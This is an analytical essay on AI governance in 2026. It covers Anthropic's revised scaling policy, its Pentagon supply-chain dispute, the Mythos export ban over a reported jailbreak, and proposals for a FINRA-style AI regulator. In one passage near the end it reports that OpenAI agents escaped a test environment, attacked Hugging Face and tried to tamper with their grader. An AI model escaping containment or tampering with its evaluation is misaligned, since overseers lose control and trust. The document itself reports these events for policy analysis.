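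But Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". The old footnote would have let it lower its safeguards once a careless competitor was at or near a threshold. Anthropic didn't claim that one was, and rewrote the policy in advance. It said the alternative was to define ASL-4 so weakly that it could easily comply, which would have undermined the policy's purpose. Changing the promise openly was more honest, but it also meant that Anthropic gave up the promise before finding out what keeping it would require at the higher levels.

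### Reactions among people worried about AI risk

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected the change to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't go back on, which he called "binding ourselves to the mast".

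Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agreed that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to drop the pledge, but called the decision a "gut punch" and the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He didn't conclude that the company had stopped caring about safety. He thought it would now do whatever it considered right, and outsiders would have to decide how much they trusted its judgement.

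Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, reasonably asked where he had called it that beforehand.

In another LessWrong discussion, of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that policies like the RSP had always depended on becoming regulation, and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead because regulation was now "extremely unlikely". This is too pessimistic about the states, because California and New York had already made safety frameworks compulsory. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and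 the European Union's AI Act. But neither state law requires companies to pause, which was the part of the RSP that Anthropic had just dropped.

A second participant replied that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because that depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. This is largely right, since under version 2.2 Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had passed a threshold, and the board could change the rules. But the pledge still gave outsiders a specific commitment they could criticize the company for breaking.

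### Two ways to read the change

The change may discredit self-governance, because the laboratory best known for caution promised to pause, then decided it couldn't sustain the promise while its competitors were free to continue. A law that applied to every frontier developer would reduce this problem, because a company wouldn't lose ground to domestic competitors by obeying it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

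If so, the people who fought AI regulation helped make the pledge untenable, though it's hard to say how much. Congress had passed no law on frontier models under Biden either, and the companies would have competed fiercely in any political climate. Anthropic later said this kind of law was missing, but it had asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, which would have gone further than the state laws that survived.

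A less favourable interpretation is that Anthropic loosened its rules and kept its good reputation, a risk identified in the self-governance thesis. The policy still has "Responsible" in its name. Its Roadmaps and Risk Reports give legislators more evidence of diligence than before, even though the company has promised less. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had dropped its core commitment, but still described it as arguably the only major developer that emphasised its safety responsibilities.

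SB 53 may not cover the RSP, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with such laws. California can probably enforce that framework but not the additional promises in the RSP, which Anthropic calls voluntary.

Anthropic's reputation did suffer. Headlines in Semafor and PC Gamer presented the change as a retreat from safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the end of November, the company faced "mounting criticism" from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. But the thesis is about lawmakers and the general public, who pay much less attention to the details of an RSP.

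### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence would be what lawmakers said about the change, whether in committee hearings or in findings written into bills, like those in SB 53. If sponsors of AI bills cited it as proof that voluntary promises fail, it probably strengthened the demand for binding rules. If opponents cited Anthropic's Risk Reports as proof that companies were already open about the dangers, the thesis would look stronger.

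The White House recommended "industry-led standards" to Congress less than a month after Anthropic weakened the best-known one. Anthropic's change evidently hadn't persuaded the administration that such standards were unreliable. But the administration had opposed strict rules long before, so we can infer little from this about the effect of Anthropic's reputation.

Anthropic's requests fit the first interpretation better. In July it called for the government to have the power to block releases, which would restore by law some of the restraint Anthropic had stopped promising and impose it on competitors too. However, Anthropic risked little by asking while Congress was unlikely to agree.

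Voluntary pauses are harder to interpret. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, so it could evidently still hold back without the old pledge. Nolan reported that its shares rose on the news, which is weak evidence that a company can show restraint without losing investors. A legislator could take the pause as a sign that the industry can regulate itself. It would be more revealing if Anthropic held back a model while a competitor released a stronger one and took its customers.

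## The government and Anthropic's own limits on its models, 2026

Anthropic also governs itself by restricting who may use its models and for what. In 2026 federal officials responded to such restrictions in two cases. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without two limits that Anthropic insisted on, and the White House worried about what hackers could do with Claude Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had already decided not to release to the public. In each case Anthropic had set a safety rule that no law required, and officials had to decide whether to leave the matter to the company. Both disputes are therefore relevant to self-governance, though neither began as a complaint about regulation.

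### The demand for "all lawful use"

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the military came to use Claude widely, partly through software from Palantir. Talks about its terms broke down in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

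Under the Pentagon's wording, only the law would limit what the military did with Claude. If an agency can lawfully buy location records for millions of Americans from data brokers, it could ask Claude to turn them into profiles of individuals unless the contract ruled this out. Officials could reasonably object that people who answer to voters, not a supplier, should make such decisions. Their objection is weaker where Congress has passed no law on the subject, because nobody outside the executive branch has set a limit.

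The two sides also describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That covers far more than the two uses Anthropic had named, and Amodei has described much narrower rules. In June he told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International attributes to the United States. He said such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

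Anthropic's refusal may have done little to restrict the military. OpenAI hurried to make its own deal with the Pentagon, reportedly without the constraints Anthropic had sought, hours before the United States went to war with Iran. The Pentagon also kept using Claude in that war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. A limit that one company sets for itself has the same weakness as the old pledge to pause, because a customer can go to a competitor.

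### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials normally reserve this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results so far conflict.

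| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may compromise a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system, or extract its data |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for public speech | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
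| Position in early December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and made the block permanent in August. The Pentagon may stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But it may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

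The Washington court took a much broader view of the government's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour and asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe, the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that a supplier could be a risk without intending any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malicious intent.

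The majority's evidence is fairly thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model for government customers after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. They also considered it harmless error that the Pentagon skipped procedures FASCSA requires before an exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

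Under the two rulings, a company that uses Claude in planning software for the Army must remove it if a contracting officer says so in writing, but the company can keep using Claude for its civilian customers.

Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that figure. The exclusion evidently did not deter investors, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

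On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by early December.

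### How far Anthropic's views were the reason

The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, and she cited complaints in Pentagon records about its "hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington found no connection between the FASCSA order and Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, and attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term.

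Some officials disliked Anthropic's politics before the talks failed. The Wall Street Journal reported that people close to Sacks had examined whether Claude was "woke". When Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the military would use xAI's Grok, he criticised "woke AI", and Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. None of this proves that hostility caused the designation two months later.

Michael gave only a contractual reason in November. He said the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers, so terms that stop them from using Claude for weapons create a risk for the whole supply chain. This could explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its contractors' military work as well as its own, but not why the government also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Political dislike, or anger at the company's public criticism, is a more plausible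 reason for that.

Anthropic's warnings about AI came up more directly in November, when a think tank that is aligned with Trump but doesn't speak for the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. The think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

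Whatever the motive, the Washington ruling makes self-governance riskier for other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the government could now use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims. An AI company that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks could lose its place in defence contracts without doing anything malicious. If the ruling stands, some companies will probably decide not to set such limits.

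### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called *Project Glasswing*, it gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

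Anthropic had no legal duty to hold Mythos back, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) notes. Some unauthorised people reportedly gained access despite the restriction.

Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in leading financiers to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April Amodei met members of the administration, and the White House became friendlier towards him. GZERO Media suggests the administration may have wanted access to the model.

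The government was soon treating Anthropic as both a danger and a valued supplier. Platformer reported that one group of officials was phasing out the company's models while another was trying to give agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. That use is better evidence of the model's abilities than Anthropic's own announcement. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" from the contract dispute.

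The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government users as well, which Anthropic denied. The administration wanted a tighter limit than the company had chosen, only weeks after punishing it for limiting military use. Anthropic later expanded the project. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on, and the company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

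### From voluntary testing to an export ban

By early May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

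Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a process with three main steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
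3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last step closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps pick the participants. Developers can decline to take part, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called the order a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach.

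Sacks, who had earlier dismissed Anthropic's warnings as fearmongering, helped keep the order weak. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he secured the voluntary framework and the 30-day window while others wanted mandatory testing. Officials had previously considered 90 days. A legal analysis published by Mondaq warns that taking part may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

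Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more forceful step and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

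The government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the finding came from Amazon. Amazon's cloud business was one of the launch partners in Project Glasswing. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to NSA reviewers as well.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models. It had received no written details of the government's concern. It said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a British state body that tests advanced models) and private testers had helped it spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal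 jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

These tests make the safeguards look strong, but they don't rule out narrower weaknesses. Anthropic admitted that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, and argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would halt almost all new releases across the industry. That seems right if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, though the company was judging its own product.

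Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those standards.

The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had by then committed to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. He lifted the rest of the ban on 30 June, 18 days after it began, and said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. This was close to the mandatory approval that Trump had ruled out at the start of the month. The approval applied to one company and followed no published standard, so other developers couldn't tell how to avoid the same treatment.

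### Why oversight grew

In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished Anthropic for a limit the company had set for itself. With Mythos, Anthropic's voluntary restraint preceded a review process, testing agreements with its competitors and a temporary ban. Under the self-governance thesis, Anthropic's caution should have reassured officials that they did not need to intervene.

Anthropic's caution may even have alarmed officials in Washington. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces their concern to Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting the release of Mythos. A company's warning about danger is more believable when the company gives up sales because of it. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told GZERO Media that, especially after Mythos, making sure laboratories live up to their own safeguards had become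 a core part of any legislative framework. His conclusion directly contradicts the thesis.

But the model's abilities alone could explain all of this, regardless of Anthropic's reputation. Officials feared attacks on banks and hospitals, and they would probably have feared them just as much if a less careful company had built Mythos. In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of what the model could do. OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Since officials treated two companies with different reputations similarly, capability looks like the main cause. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres, which gave the administration another reason to act.

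This explanation weakens the evidence against the thesis. If officials would have stepped in anyway, their intervention shows only that Anthropic's good reputation wasn't enough to stop them. They might have gone further without that reputation. If a developer had released Mythos to everyone and a hospital had been attacked, Trump might have signed a mandatory order instead of a voluntary one.

A supporter of the thesis could therefore argue that cooperative companies made a voluntary system look adequate. But the Axios account attributes the voluntary system to Sacks, who opposed binding rules long before Mythos. In the order, Trump justified his approach by the need to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and didn't mention the companies' safety record.

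## The proposal for an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, August 2026

The export ban on Claude Fable 5 showed AI companies that the US government could take a model off the market without publishing a standard for doing so. That summer several of their leaders asked for a permanent system instead. One proposal copied the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), meaning it writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. In August 2026 Sacks called the AI version a government agency in disguise and said Amodei was behind it.

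### Where the proposal came from

Others proposed such a regulator before Amodei did. Mark Thomas writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that he suggested the idea in April, soon after studying AI governance at Harvard Law School, and that Google adopted it in a policy paper in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

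Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. The plan would put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, notes that it was unclear which tests the administration wanted or who would pay for them.

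In a June essay, Amodei had proposed a stricter regulator, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside auditors would check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model failed, he wanted its release "blocked or reversed", according to Coin Insider. The agency would have this power from its first day, Axios reported.

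Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent" in July. On 15 August Amodei (2026) wrote on X that he was "also supportive of Demis Hassabis' ideas around a FINRA-like entity". So Anthropic's leaders backed the proposal, but Sacks exaggerated their role in it. Sacks had been friendlier to the idea in July, when he said it had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

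### How FINRA works

Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. For stockbrokers, the system has four main parts:

1. Firms that trade securities for the public must generally join FINRA, and their fees pay for it.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members. New rules normally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also add to them or delete them.
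3. FINRA's staff examine the members. It can fine or suspend a firm that breaks the rules, or expel it, which usually ends its business with the public.
4. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA is a private body, but its rules have the force of law. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry doesn't hold a majority.

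### What an AI version would do

The body Hassabis proposed would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored high enough on them would count as a frontier laboratory. The rule would cover foreign developers and open-weight models, but exempt start-ups and universities with less capable models.

The body would test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. AI companies would help design the first tests. Later, the body would write secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

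At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories, which raises antitrust questions.

Hassabis left out much of what makes FINRA powerful. He didn't say which agency would supervise the body, how many board seats the laboratories would get, or what penalties it could impose. Thomas filled many of these gaps. He would make membership compulsory for developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations, and give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. The body's staff would audit how developers train their models and test models that a company uses only internally. For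 the most serious violations, a government supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines. Thomas accepts that compulsory membership would need an act of Congress.

### The quarrel between Baker, Amodei and Sacks

Amodei endorsed the FINRA idea while responding to a second-hand story from Gavin Baker. According to the story, which Anthropic denied, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. He thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who also responded, "for setting the record straight". But he added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard a version of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messaging, according to The Code, which archived the exchange. The similarity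 to his public messaging explains why the rumour spread, but it isn't evidence that Amodei said it.

Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing power, but that this was very different from saying only one or a few companies would exist. He also rejected the "false choice" between spreading AI widely without regulation and using regulation to keep it in a few hands. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people outside the Silicon Valley "bubble" see regulation as something that "constrains corporate power". He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 to show that Anthropic's proposals spare smaller companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Defends AI Regulation As Shield Against Corporate Monopolies*.

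Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks as saying that the "S" in SRO was "a total fig leaf" for an agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing, that China would win because it wouldn't adopt the same limits, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". He thought the plan repackaged what Amodei had always wanted, an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

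Krishnan told the Financial Times that there would be no "FDA for AI". An SRO would let the administration keep that promise and still have someone test models. Kahn thought Trump was more likely to accept a body that was voluntary at first and somewhat separate from the government. Sacks's "fig leaf" description therefore has some merit, because part of the attraction was that the new body wouldn't look like a licensing agency.

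But Sacks overstated his case when he said the proposed body would not be self-regulation at all. FINRA also answers to a federal agency, and its members must obey it. A self-regulatory organization differs from an ordinary agency in who writes the first draft of the rules, who pays and who sits on the board. Hassabis settled only some of these points, so the laboratories could end up largely running the body or having little say in it.

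Kahn replied to Sacks in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that California's new law had made this less true. He wrote that food safety rules probably do favour large chains, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. He made the same point about licensing drivers and inspecting cars.

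The comparison with restaurants and cars is a good answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it's less useful for judging a requirement for approval before release. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so restaurants can remain numerous under rules that would discourage new AI developers. And American carmakers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards, without waiting for a government test.

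### Queues and competition with China

Sacks pointed out that the FDA and FAA can take years to approve a product. Hassabis proposed a much shorter review. If eight developers each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, the body would have 48 reviews a year and would need to run about four at once to avoid a queue. That would take money, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. But industry fees could pay for it, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* emphasises that the body would then not have to wait for Congress to approve a budget.

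The 30 days apply only to the voluntary stage. Hassabis set no deadline for decisions once passing became compulsory, and a developer whose model failed would have to fix it and try again, so Sacks has good reason to want a time limit in the law. But the Fable ban came without any such law, so rejecting the proposal would not guarantee quick releases.

Even a month's delay could matter in competition with China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models sooner than many experts had expected. Under Hassabis's plan a Chinese model would face the same test before deployment in the United States, but its developer could sell it everywhere else without waiting. Thomas also expects the rules to work better for businesses than for individuals, because a determined individual could still use a foreign model.

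Kahn answered that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. This reply is weak because a labelling rule needn't delay the release of a powerful model. He also noted that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. That comparison shows that safety rules need not ruin a country's position, but it doesn't show how far a month's delay would set back an AI company.

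### Who would benefit

Amodei's claim about smaller companies is true of SB 53 but only partly true of the FINRA-style plan. A start-up that builds an app on Claude would have nothing to submit. But Hassabis would exempt companies based on what their models can do, not on their revenue, so a small company that trained a frontier model would face the same test as Google. Thomas thinks the test's costs would be trivial compared with what the company spends on computing. That's probably right about fees, but a long delay could hurt a company with only one product and little cash. Anthropic's June proposal used financial thresholds, which would have protected such a company better.

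Sacks has a stronger argument about open-weight models. On All-In he predicted that regulators would in effect ban them by applying safety standards they cannot meet, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Open and closed models can compete on equal terms if the test measures whether a model can help someone make a virus. But an open-weight model will almost certainly fail a test that requires safeguards users cannot remove, because anyone can download and retrain it. Such a rule might be justified for a very dangerous model, but it would also remove competitors to Anthropic that give their models away.

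According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Thomas would have the government test open-weight models at public expense and keep a list of those it had cleared. These ideas would help, but none guarantees that the board would choose a fair test.

### FINRA's record on capture and enforcement

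The criticisms of FINRA that Kahn collected are mostly that it is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend enough on compliance.

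FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. It did not use the label in the first year after gaining this power, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct. Bennett's criticism is more persuasive because he knows the system from the inside.

Sacks says FINRA protects big banks and blocks start-ups. The whistleblowers' complaints of leniency fit the first claim, but low fines don't keep new firms out. To support the second claim, he would need to show that FINRA's rules stop good small firms from entering the market or force them to close. An AI regulator could have both faults if it required expensive paperwork from newcomers and overlooked violations by the companies that fund it.

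Capture could be easier in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without disturbing the market. A FINRA for AI might have fewer than ten important members. Expelling Anthropic or OpenAI would cut off millions of users, including parts of the government, so the threat would be hard to believe. Blocking a single model would be more realistic, since customers could keep using the previous one.

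Thomas proposes funding the body through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. The government supervisor would decide who must join, because existing members would benefit from making that decision themselves. Independent governors would hold a majority on the board, although FINRA's board already has one and still faces complaints of leniency.

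The law may also limit how independent the body can be. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Thomas thinks an SRO can be lawful, but he accepts that the government must approve a private body's rules before they take effect and must also be able to enforce them. The design closest to Sacks's description would therefore be the safest in court.

Thomas still sees a reason to prefer a private board. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the board's members. That would appeal to Anthropic after its treatment by the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, but it can't have been Amodei's main concern, since he had asked for a federal agency in June.

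### Between self-governance and a licensing agency

Critics of the FINRA idea on All-In suggested a body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films without government supervision, according to Summify's summary of the same episode (2026). Such a body would be much closer to self-governance than what Hassabis proposed.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Must developers comply? | Who can stop a release? |
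|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy, such as the RSP | The company | No | Only the company |
| A body like the film industry's | The industry | No | Only the company |
| Hassabis's plan, voluntary stage | A standards body under federal oversight | No | Only the company |
| Hassabis's plan, compulsory stage | The same standards body | Yes, to deploy in the United States | The standards body |
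| Amodei's June proposal | A federal agency | Yes | The federal agency |

Supporters of the self-governance thesis can point to the first reaction of Sacks, who usually opposed regulation but preferred this plan to direct government control. If enough politicians agreed with him, an industry body with weak rules could replace a stronger public agency, as the thesis predicts. Amodei may have made this easier by supporting a plan that starts with voluntary tests, two months after he asked for an agency that could block releases immediately.

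The thesis also depends on a laboratory's good reputation causing the substitution, and there is little evidence of that here. Sacks objected to direct government regulation on principle, and the endorsements that Kahn quotes don't mention any company's safety record. Hassabis's personal standing probably helped the proposal. Axios describes him as a scientist who commands "rare respect across AI's warring camps", and a less trusted executive might have struggled to win praise from both Altman and Musk.

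The compulsory stage counts against the thesis, because two leading laboratories were telling officials that company policies were not enough and supporting a body that could keep their own models off the American market. But Hassabis gave no date for this stage. It would begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust", and he didn't say who would decide that. A developer that wanted to avoid compulsion could keep finding faults in the tests. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, saw this weakness and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules, along with independent audits. Thomas would let the supervisor set a legal deadline for any rule it wanted, and write the rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one.

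## Calls for binding rules and a voluntary accord, September to November 2026

While the FINRA-style body was still a proposal, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. By the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies had signed an accord at the White House. The accord carries no legal penalties. If companies' promises ever replace law, as the self-governance thesis predicts, they would probably do so through an agreement like this one.

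### Amodei's call to slow down

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. He said AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

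Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay he published on 12 September. His other main reason for slowing down was that companies were using AI to build better AI, so new models were arriving faster than safety research could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like an employee's.
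2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei was less hopeful about the third step. He thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still.

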